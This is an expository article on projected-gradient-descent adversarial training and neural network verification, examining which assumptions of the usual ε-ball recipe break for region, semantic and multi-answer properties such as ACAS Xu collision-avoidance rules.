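# Training neural networks to satisfy properties that are not ε-balls around data points

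## Properties, ε-balls and how PGD training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and training sets those weights from examples. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures with their correct labels; for a flight controller, they are sensor readings with the correct command. Good answers on examples are often not enough for engineers who put a network into an aircraft or a car. They also want the network to satisfy a property, which is a statement about its output over a whole set of inputs. Nearly all of those inputs are missing from any dataset.

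Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to train a network to satisfy a property. Each training step searches for inputs on which the network does badly, then updates the weights to improve the output on those inputs. Researchers developed the method for one kind of property, that the network's answer should stay the same if an input moves by no more than a small distance ε. The inputs within distance ε of a given input form its ε-ball. Many properties don't take this form. A rule for an aircraft may cover every combination of speed and distance within certain limits, whether or not a training example lies nearby. A rule for a language model may concern what a request means. How well PGD training works for such properties depends on which parts of it require an ε-ball.

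Researchers began using ε-balls because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Two groups described them in 2013. In an example from Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier labelled a picture "pig" with 91% confidence. After faint noise, computed to change the label and multiplied by 0.005, was added to the picture, the classifier labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, so it seemed natural to require the same label everywhere within a small distance of each picture.

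### Writing a property down

Let f be the network and θ its weights. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write a property as

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q defines what the output must satisfy for those inputs. One example, which doesn't refer to any training example, is a property for ACAS Xu, an experimental set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The precondition holds when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the highest of the five scores, where the highest score marks the worst advice.

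A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. A single counterexample refutes the property, but even a million passing inputs do not prove it, since the precondition usually covers infinitely many inputs.

Robustness to small changes fits the same form once there is a measure of distance. The ε-ball around an input x₀ is the set

B(x₀; ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε},

and its shape depends on the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root. With two coordinates the ℓ∞ ball is a square of side 2ε and the ℓ2 ball is a disc of radius ε. In higher dimensions the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, which is why some authors call it an ε-cube.

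The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A change of 0.1 in every pixel has ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A change of 0.5 in one pixel has size 0.5 under both norms. So an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains only the first change, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains only the second.

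Local robustness around a data point x₀ with label y is then

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε then f(x) gives class y the highest score.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls this classification robustness. It defines standard robustness with the same precondition, the ε-ball, but with the postcondition ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ for some tolerance δ, which does not mention the label. A network can satisfy standard robustness but not classification robustness, because a fall in confidence from 51% to 49% may change the predicted class even though the output has hardly changed.

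### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's output on x gets further from the correct answer y. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the data distribution D:

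minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ].

Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by taking a small batch of examples, computing how the loss would change with each weight, moving all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating with the next batch.

Nothing in this objective refers to inputs near the examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each example by the worst loss in the ball around it:

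minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over x′ ∈ B(x; ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Min-max problems of this type go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the worst input in each ball is chosen after the weights and with full knowledge of them. Weights that defend only against an earlier attack therefore gain nothing. The objective averages this worst-case loss over the data points, and it does not constrain the network on inputs that lie outside all the balls.

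If this objective were close to zero, almost no example would have an allowed change that fools the network. But this holds only for the true maximum of the loss inside the ball, which is hard to find because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks there. Exact methods can find it, but *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online notes to the Mądry–Kolter tutorial, rules them out for training because they would have to solve an integer program for every example on every pass through the data. Adversarial training instead uses a search that finds a high point but may miss the highest.

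### The search and the weight update

Gradient descent can train the weights because the loss is differentiable in them. As Mądry and Kolter point out, the loss is also differentiable in the input, so gradient steps on the input can find an input with high loss while the weights stay fixed. PGD adds a rule that keeps the input inside the ε-ball. For one training example (x, y), it runs as follows.

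1. Pick a starting point x⁰ uniformly at random in B(x; ε).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point xᵗ. Keep only the sign of each coordinate, plus or minus, and move every coordinate by the step size α in that direction: z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)).
3. Project z back into the ball, meaning replace it by the nearest allowed point. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
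4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the last point, x′.
5. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x′, y) with respect to the weights, average it over the batch, and take an ordinary descent step on θ.

The name is a little misleading, since steps 2 to 4 climb the loss. It comes from descent on the negative of the loss.

For an ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each coordinate to its allowed range. For example, if the input is (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.07, each coordinate may range from 0.4 to 0.6. To keep the numbers simple, the search starts at the centre, and the gradient signs are (+, −) for the first two steps. The first step reaches (0.57, 0.43), which is inside the square, so projection doesn't change it. The second reaches (0.64, 0.36), where both coordinates are out of range, and clipping moves the point to the corner (0.6, 0.4). Further steps with the same signs end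 at that corner again. If the first sign turned negative there, the next step would reach (0.53, 0.33), and clipping would give (0.53, 0.4), so the search can leave a corner by moving along an edge of the square.

Projecting onto an ℓ2 ball uses a different one-line formula, which shortens the displacement from the centre to the ball's radius if the point lies outside the ball. The point (0.64, 0.36) is displaced from the centre (0.5, 0.5) by (0.14, −0.14), which has length about 0.198. Shortening this to the radius of 0.1 moves the point to roughly (0.571, 0.429). For images, PGD usually also clips every pixel to between 0 and 1.

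The sign in step 2 discards the size of the gradient, and Mądry and colleagues say they chose it because it makes the step size easier to set. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, with 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε (0.4 and 14) but less than 2ε, so a search from the centre can reach any face of the cube, but a search that starts on one face cannot reach the opposite one.

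PGD takes many steps because training on the output of a single step can fail completely. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε from the data point and needs much less computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images but 0.0% of PGD-altered ones. The network had fitted the narrow set of inputs that one step can reach. Training with a weak search can therefore produce a network that looks robust when tested with the same search but fails against a stronger one.

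The random start guards against a milder form of the same problem. According to the tutorial notes, if the search always began at the data point itself, training could flatten the loss exactly there and leave it steep right beside it. When testing a network, people also use restarts, which means they run several searches from different random points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues saw no use for restarts during training, because each example gets a new random start on each pass through the data. Restarts make a visible difference in testing. The PGD-trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack with one start, and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with twenty.

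Step 5 treats x′ as an ordinary training input. This needs justification, because the aim is to reduce the worst loss in the ball, and the worst point shifts when the weights change. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, if the loss is smooth in the weights and x′ is the only maximiser, the gradient of the worst loss equals the gradient of the loss at x′, so the shift of the worst point has no effect to first order.

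Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, because its units have kinks and PGD returns a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up a negligible part of the space, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update makes progress there. I think this justifies the step only for the region the search has covered. The rest of their case is the empirical observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training.

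PGD training still makes networks much more robust. An ordinarily trained wide network on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues considered far from satisfactory. Network size also matters, since their smallest networks gave the same class for every input after PGD training.

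### Training, attacking and proving

PGD is used both during and after training. During training, it supplies the inputs for the weight update. After training, with the weights frozen, the same search tests whether the network satisfies the property. In this second use, PGD is a falsifier, which is a program that looks for counterexamples but may miss them. A counterexample shows that the property is false, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is true.

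A verifier takes the network, P and Q and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input or to find a counterexample, though in practice it may run out of time. Casadio and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all instances. The meaning of Q varies in this literature because a verifier's query often describes the unwanted output, in which case "no solution" means that the property holds.

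Neural network verification has a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That round and the latest one both used the ONNX file format for networks and VNN-LIB for properties (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

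A small experiment in the tutorial notes shows how large the gap can be between the error an attack finds and the error bound that can be proved. An ordinary MNIST classifier had an error rate of 71% under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1. PGD training reduced this to 2.8%, and longer or randomised attacks barely raised it. The experiment then used interval bounds to try to prove robustness. This method needs little computation. It passes the whole cube through the network layer by layer and tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. At ε = 0.1 it could not certify a single test image, and it gave a useful answer only at ε = 0.0001, a thousand times smaller. The true worst-case error at ε = 0.1 is therefore between 2.8% and 100%. The strong attacks make a figure near the bottom of that range plausible, but they do not prove it. Certified training is designed to close this gap by reducing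 the provable bound itself.

Because the answers can differ so much, it matters which one a paper reports. Casadio and colleagues define three measures for a property that should hold in the ball around each point of a dataset:

- Constraint accuracy: draw n random inputs from each ball, take the share that satisfy Q, and average over the dataset. It estimates how rarely a user would run into a violation by chance.
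- Constraint security: run an attack, usually PGD, once for each data point, and take the share of points for which the attack's output still satisfies Q.
- Constraint satisfaction: take the share of data points for which Q holds on the entire ball. Only a verifier can establish this.

The names need some care, since an earlier system for training with logical constraints, DL2, used "constraint accuracy" for what is here constraint security.

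Constraint satisfaction can never exceed constraint accuracy or constraint security, because a property that holds on the whole ball holds at every random sample and at whatever point an attack returns. Either constraint accuracy or constraint security can be the higher of the two, though in practice random sampling gives much higher scores. Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in the ordinary way and tested it for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.30%, its constraint accuracy was 85.64%, and its constraint security was 0.49%. In 784 dimensions, following the gradient finds inputs that violate the property far more easily than random sampling does.

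Constraint satisfaction also falls as the ball grows. *Property-Driven Training*, part of the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties of neural networks, reports results for a clothing-image classifier on 500 images. At four increasing values of ε, the classifier was proved robust for 82.6%, 29.8%, 3.8% and 0% of the images.

Sampling and attacks do not need a ball, and Flinkow and colleagues run both in whatever region the precondition describes. If the property concerns one fixed region, as in the aircraft example, satisfaction is a yes-or-no result for the network rather than the share of balls in a dataset for which the property holds.

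## The assumptions that make PGD training work on a ball

Several authors write that training with projected gradient descent (PGD) works only for robustness. According to the Vehicle tutorial, PGD "can only optimise for one concrete property", which is robustness on an ε-ball. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) consider DL2, a system for training with logical constraints, "limited to robustness properties" because it uses PGD for statements about every input in a set.

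They credit this point to Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, where the claim is weaker. Ślusarz and colleagues observe that the properties DL2's developers trained for in this way concerned robustness, and that DL2's logic had no symbol for "for every". Both remarks describe what people had done with PGD by then, and neither shows that PGD can do nothing else.

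If the strong claim were true, it would rule out much of what engineers want from a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) sorts the properties that people verify into three groups. Geometric properties, such as local robustness in an ε-ball around a data point, concern the neighbourhood of the data. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, must hold for any input. Domain-specific properties, such as the rules for ACAS Xu, come from what the inputs mean.

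The claim is largely true of the usual adversarial training procedure but false of PGD itself. PGD is a search method that needs only a function with a gradient and a way to return a point to the allowed set. The usual training procedure adds a data point, its label, a small cube around the point and a fixed loss.

### Running PGD on other sets

PGD works the same way if another set S replaces the ball. It starts at a point in S, steps along the gradient, and moves to the nearest point of S. Ordinary PGD training on images already replaces the ball with another set. If a pixel has brightness 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the ball allows values from −0.2 to 0.4, but only 0 to 0.4 are valid. Training clips the values to the valid range, so PGD searches a box that is no longer centred on the data point.

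Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, made the choice of set part of their method. A user writes a constraint on a training input x and a second input z, and DL2 looks for a z that violates it. One way to do this is to put everything into a single loss and minimise it. For robustness that loss would be

max(0, ‖x − z‖∞ − ε) + max(0, s(z) − δ),

where s(z) is the network's score for the correct class and δ is the score that it should exceed. The first term is zero when z lies in the ball, and the second is zero when the score is too low. A z that makes both zero is a counterexample, apart from the borderline case of a score exactly equal to δ. But the terms differ in size, so gradient steps tend to reduce one and neglect the other.

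DL2 therefore takes some conditions on z out of the loss and enforces them by projection. It does this when the conditions confine z to a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a fast projection onto that set exists. Fischer and colleagues name line segments and the balls of three norms. Boxes also qualify, because clipping projects onto them. DL2's separate language for querying trained networks accepts boxes explicitly and searches them with a different optimiser, L-BFGS-B.

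In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues object that DL2 mentions boxes without explaining why they would be useful, and that its experiments use only ε-balls. DL2's segment constraint is an exception. It takes two training images that are close together but have different labels, and requires the output to change in proportion along the line between them. Training raised constraint accuracy, in DL2's sense of the term, from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST, and from 21.24% to 53.16% on a dataset of clothing images. The robustness constraint reached 99.96% on MNIST, but little of this difference can be attributed to the shape of the set, because the robustness runs used 50 PGD steps instead of 5 and gave the constraint twenty times as much weight.

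The Vehicle tutorial also attributes the limit to the recipe. It proposes a new objective, whose loss is derived from the property the user wrote. Vehicle's default samplers still follow the gradient to find inputs that make this loss high, as FGSM does.

### A data point says where to search

Adversarial training runs each search around a training example, which is reasonable if the network will only receive inputs close to its data. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network in operation receives inputs from only a small part of the input space, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. Since nobody can define that part exactly, specifications approximate it by small regions around the training inputs. The argument is persuasive for photographs, because almost every point in pixel space is noise that no camera would produce.

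The case for searching only near data points is much less persuasive when a controller's inputs are a few sensor readings. Suppose a collision-avoidance network has two inputs, distance and closing speed, both scaled from 0 to 1. The recorded flights contain no distance below 0.3, and the property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the distance is below 0.1. With ε = 0.05, searches around the recorded points never reach a distance below 0.25, so the network could give the forbidden advice everywhere below 0.1 without changing the adversarial loss. Dangerous encounters are rare in records of normal flight, so such gaps are likely where the safety rule applies. Outside researchers who want to train on the ACAS Xu properties are worse off still, because the system's developers never released the training data.

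Simple arithmetic shows how little of a region the balls can cover. Take five inputs, each scaled to [0, 1], and ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm. Each ball is a cube of side 0.1, so its volume is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

A dataset of 10,000 points then covers at most 10% of the space, and only if no balls overlap or extend past the edge. Real data cluster, so their balls overlap and cover less. With ten inputs, one ball fills 0.1¹⁰ of the space, and 10,000 balls cover at most one millionth. Covering the whole space would take at least 100,000 balls for five inputs and ten billion for ten. Balls in the ℓ2 norm cover even less, since with five inputs and the same ε, an ℓ2 ball has about a sixth of the cube's volume.

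A larger ε improves coverage, but for 10,000 balls to cover the ten-input space, each would need a side of about 0.4, or ε = 0.2. Such a ball spans 40% of every sensor's range, and one correct answer is unlikely to hold throughout it.

Even when coverage is low, the property may hold outside the balls, because networks often generalise. Coverage is far lower for images, where it isn't considered a problem. With ε = 0.3, the balls around all 60,000 MNIST training images fill less than 10⁻¹⁶⁸ of the pixel space. Coverage matters when the precondition includes the whole region, because parts without data may then go unsearched throughout training unless the search takes its starting points from the region itself.

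### The label says what is correct

The weight update gives the altered input x′ the same label as the original x. If the true label changes inside the ball, the label of x is wrong for part of the ball.

For example, suppose a network has to classify a pressure reading between 0 and 1 as "high" if it is at least 0.5 and "normal" otherwise. The training data include 0.48, labelled "normal", and 0.53, labelled "high", and ε is 0.05. The ball around 0.48 runs from 0.43 to 0.53, so training penalises the answer "high" even between 0.50 and 0.53, where it is correct. PGD makes this worse than random sampling would. If the network correctly answers "high" at 0.53, the loss for the label "normal" is large there, so PGD ends its search at that point and the update pushes the network towards answering "normal".

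The ball around 0.53 runs from 0.48 to 0.58, so the two balls overlap between 0.48 and 0.53, where the objective requires both answers. Let p be the probability of "high" at some point in the overlap. The worst loss in the "normal" ball is at least −ln(1 − p), and the worst loss in the "high" ball is at least −ln p. The sum of these bounds is smallest at p = ½, where each equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average of the two worst-case losses therefore cannot fall below ln 2, regardless of the network's size or training time.

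The Vehicle tutorial describes the problems of wrong and contradictory labels in data augmentation, which adds random points from each ball to the training set under the original label. Adversarial training has the same problems because it copies labels in the same way. Neither problem occurs if every ball is small enough to stay on one side of the true boundary. People who choose ε for images hope to guarantee this, but images with similar pixel values don't always have the same content.

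A more basic difficulty with region properties is that a point the search finds far from all the data has no label to copy. Standard robustness needs no label, but it needs a data point x₀ to compare with. For a rule such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' at short range", the postcondition itself has to define what counts as an error.

### Projection is clipping

Projection onto a cube needs only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The same operation works for any box, but not when the limit for one coordinate depends on the value of another.

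A precondition might require two inputs between 0 and 1 to satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A gradient step may lead to (0.8, 0.6). Clipping each coordinate to [0, 1] leaves this point unchanged, although its sum is 1.4. The nearest allowed point is (0.6, 0.4), found by subtracting 0.2 from both coordinates. This formula is still short and quick to compute, so PGD can handle the precondition, but a program that only clips cannot. Flinkow and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2025 case study of a gliding drone. The original rules limit the drone's height depending on its horizontal position. Their framework could not represent those rules exactly because it stores one constant lower and upper bound per input.

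PGD can fail under some preconditions even when the projection is easy to compute. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss inputs that represent categories, such as "yes" and "no" encoded as 0 and 1. If the allowed set contains only those two values, a step of 0.07 from 0 reaches 0.07, and projection returns it to 0. Every later step does the same, so the search never reaches "no". The common workaround is to allow all values from 0 to 1. PGD can then move, but it may end at 0.97, which corresponds to no real input. Training would then use counterexamples that cannot occur, and a verifier might reject a network because of them.

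Fischer and colleagues report that DL2 training took roughly ten times as long per epoch (one pass through the data) when the constraint required a search, and about twice as long when it did not. They attribute this to the time spent on projection. But for the balls in most of their experiments, projection is little more than clipping. Each search step also requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the gradient computations probably account for most of the time.

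### The set is small enough for local search

PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss. In a small ball this is good enough, according to experiments by Mądry and colleagues. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the same ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The searches ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss fell and then rose again along the line from one peak to another. But the peaks had nearly the same height, with no outliers, so any one of them was a fair substitute for the worst input. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher, isolated peak could exist, but gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

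This evidence comes from balls of fixed radius around images. A network can behave very differently in different parts of a large region, so there is less reason to expect the loss to have peaks of similar height. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and its loss has a low peak at 0.3 and a high peak at 0.9. The network violates the property only at the high peak, and every search that starts below 0.85 climbs to the low one. A random start then leads to the violation 15% of the time. If the network has five inputs and each must start in such a 15% interval, the chance is 0.15⁵, or about one in 13,000. In the one-input example, every search in a ball of radius 0.05 around 0.9 would find the violation.

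The usual settings also limit how far a search can move. The MNIST settings allow a total change of 0.4 per coordinate, so a search that starts near one side of a region of width 1 cannot reach the other. Longer steps and many more starts reduce the problem, but the computation required rises quickly with the number of inputs.

### Danskin's theorem: when the worst input gives a valid direction

A weak search affects the weight update too. The update uses the gradient of the loss at the input the search found, and Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which this gradient describes the worst loss. Write the worst loss over a set S as

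ρ(θ) = max over x′ ∈ S of L(θ, x′).

The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and it requires the loss and its gradient in the weights to vary continuously. Let M(θ) be the set of inputs where the maximum occurs. If the weights move in direction d, the worst loss changes at the rate

ρ′(θ; d) = max over x* ∈ M(θ) of d · ∇θL(θ, x*).

A box of sensor readings meets the requirement on S as well as a ball does, and none of the conditions involve a data point.

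If there is only one worst input, with gradient g, then moving against g changes the worst loss at the rate −‖g‖². This is negative whenever g is not zero, so a small enough step reduces the worst loss. With several worst inputs, one gradient may mislead. Consider two weights, both starting at 0, and two inputs a and b with losses

L(θ, a) = 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and L(θ, b) = 1 − θ₁ + θ₂.

Both losses equal 1, so a and b are equally bad. Suppose the search returns a, where the gradient is (2, 1). A step of −0.1 times this gradient moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at a falls to 0.5, but the loss at b rises to 1.1, so the worst loss has gone up. One third of the gradient at a plus two thirds of the gradient at b gives (0, 1), and a step of −0.1 times this vector instead lowers both losses to 0.9.

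*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that Latorre and colleagues based on this observation in 2023. They pointed out that a step based on one adversarial example can make the network less robust to others around the same data point. Their method collects a finite number of adversarial examples and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

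Relying on a single worst input does less harm when the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that the gradient at any worst input is then a subgradient of ρ, the slope of a plane that touches ρ from below. A small step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the best ones, even if it temporarily raises the worst loss. This argument doesn't apply to deep networks because their loss is not convex in the weights.

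Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but inputs with almost equal losses have much the same effect when the step has a finite size. The experiments with 100,000 starts found many such inputs in each ball. Their similar losses make a local search adequate, but also make it more likely that one gradient leaves out something important. Random starts may reduce this problem during training, since successive passes through the data reach different local maxima.

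The theorem's guarantee is weaker when the search finds only a local maximum. The loss there is a lower bound on the worst loss, and reducing a lower bound need not reduce the worst loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) covers losses with kinks, where a more general version of the theorem still requires at least one globally optimal input. If the search finds only suboptimal inputs, the resulting update direction can be zero, which stalls training.

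Such a zero is easy to construct for a region property. Suppose the output must never exceed 1, and the training loss is the amount by which it does. If the search stops at a local maximum where the output is 0.8, the loss and its gradient in the weights are both zero there, so training does not correct a local maximum of 1.5 elsewhere in the region.

According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), adversarial training still works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. A plausible explanation for small balls is that the local maxima PGD finds have similar loss values. We can't apply this explanation to a large region until someone has checked that its local maxima are similar too.

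### One fixed loss expresses the requirement

For classification, cross-entropy on the label is a good stand-in for the property. If the loss at a point is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half and therefore the highest score. So if the worst-case loss over the ball is below ln 2, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly.

Even for robustness, the training loss might not match the property, so a team may train for one property and try to prove another. According to Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 paper, adversarial training improves standard robustness, whereas most work on verification checks classification robustness.

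The mismatch grows when the requirement permits several answers. Suppose a collision-avoidance network gives a probability to each of five advisories and chooses the most probable one. At short range it must not choose "clear of conflict", but any of the other four is acceptable. To use cross-entropy, an engineer has to pick one of them as the label, say "strong left". Now compare two inputs:

- At input A, the network gives "weak right" a probability of 0.90 and "strong left" 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.9, although the advice is acceptable.
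- At input B, it gives "clear of conflict" 0.50 and "strong left" 0.40. The loss is only −ln 0.40 = 0.9, although B is a counterexample.

A search that maximises this loss will return A rather than B. The update then trains the network away from the acceptable advice at A and leaves the violation at B uncorrected. A stronger search would not help, because A has the higher loss. The loss has to be derived from the postcondition, as in DL2, where it is zero exactly when the constraint holds.

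The table matches each assumption to the properties that break it.

| What the usual recipe assumes | Kind of property that breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A data point says where to search | A region property where data are sparse or absent | Advice at short range, when the recorded flights contain no close encounters |
| The label is correct throughout the set | A semantic property, or a ball that crosses a true class boundary | Pressure readings on both sides of the "high" threshold |
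| Projection is clipping | A precondition with bounds that depend on other inputs, or with separate categories | A height limit that varies with horizontal position; a yes-or-no input |
| Local search finds nearly the worst input | A region property over a large set | A violation on one narrow hill of the loss |
| One fixed loss expresses the requirement | A postcondition that permits several outputs | Any advisory except "clear of conflict" |

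## Where distance and meaning disagree

Researchers first used ε-balls for images, and the argument for them has two premises. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a network should give the same answer when an image changes but its meaning doesn't. The second is that distance corresponds to change in meaning, so a ball of the right radius contains the altered images that keep the original meaning and excludes those that don't.

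An ε-ball is too small if it excludes changes that preserve an input's meaning, because a network can then pass every robustness test and still make mistakes that no person would make. It is too large if it includes changes that alter the meaning, because training then rewards wrong answers. The same ball can have both problems, in which case no choice of ε fixes both.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One change is almost invisible and has an ℓ2 size of 24.3. The other replaces the tennis ball with a strawberry and has an ℓ2 size of 23.2, so every ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that contains the first altered image also contains the second. They call the case ambiguous because the photograph shows two objects. The same researchers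 gave two clearer cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has an ℓ2 size of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry has an ℓ2 size of 22. Random noise of the same sizes leaves both animals easy to recognise.

The ℓ2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of where they fall. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.06 looks like faint noise and has size 0.06 × √150,528 ≈ 23.3. Changing the 6,075 values in a patch of 45 by 45 pixels by 0.3 may be enough to paint over a small object, but has nearly the same size, 0.3 × √6,075 ≈ 23.4.

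### Harmless changes outside the ball

Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right does not turn it into another digit. But pixels at the edge of a stroke go from nearly black to nearly white, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is close to 1, while the usual MNIST ball has a radius of 0.3. A ball of radius 1 would include the shift, but also every possible image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that no ℓp ball represents the rotations of an image either, although training can cover rotations by searching over the angle instead of the pixels.

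Combining several norms might help. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, tested how much the balls of these norms overlap. They ran PGD attacks on ordinarily trained networks for four image datasets and checked whether each altered image also lay in the balls of the other norms. For MNIST, the radii were 1 for ℓ1, 0.3 for ℓ2 and 0.1 for ℓ∞.

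| Norm of the attack | Norm of the other ball | MNIST | Clothing | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ occur because the attacks in each norm fall outside the other norm's ball. An ℓ∞ attack that changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has an ℓ1 size of 78.4, while the ℓ1 ball's radius is only 1. An ℓ1 attack concentrates its change on a few pixels and changes at least one of them by more than 0.1. Croce and Hein note that most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so a random point of the ℓ1 ball would usually be in both, unlike the points the attacks find.

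Even where the attacks overlap, a guarantee for one norm may not carry over to another. One MNIST network trained with certified training for ℓ∞ had a proven error of at most 4.4% in the ℓ∞ ball. In the ℓ2 ball, the attacks found an error of only 2.8%, but the best proven upper bound was 100%.

Training a network to be robust under one norm can also make it less robust under another. On traffic signs, an ordinary network had an error of 60.5% under ℓ1 attacks, and certified training for ℓ∞ raised this to 87.8%. On CIFAR-10 the same method lowered the ℓ1 error from 61.0% to 51.9%, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the data.

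Croce and Hein's method pushes the decision boundary away from each training point in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. On MNIST, it gave a proved upper bound of 20.8% on the error over the union of all three balls, while no other method they tried gave a bound below 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 64.6%, and the error on unaltered images rose from 23.3% to 47.0%. A union of balls contains more harmless changes than a single ball, but it still excludes the one-pixel shift and includes every change of meaning that any of its balls contains.

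Similarly, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that withstands a limited number of word-piece substitutions can still fail on paraphrases, and defending against one class of attack sometimes makes another class more effective.

### Changes of meaning inside the ball

Research on balls that are too large grew out of *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). The paper argued that classifiers rely on a few highly predictive features and ignore much of what people use to tell classes apart. It attributed this largely to cross-entropy, which does not train a network to account for everything in the input that depends on the class.

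Tramèr and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Let O(x) be the label that people give to an input x. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which

f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

In this kind of adversarial example, the correct answer changes but the network's answer does not. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "sensitivity-based" for the more familiar kind, in which the network's answer changes when it should stay the same.

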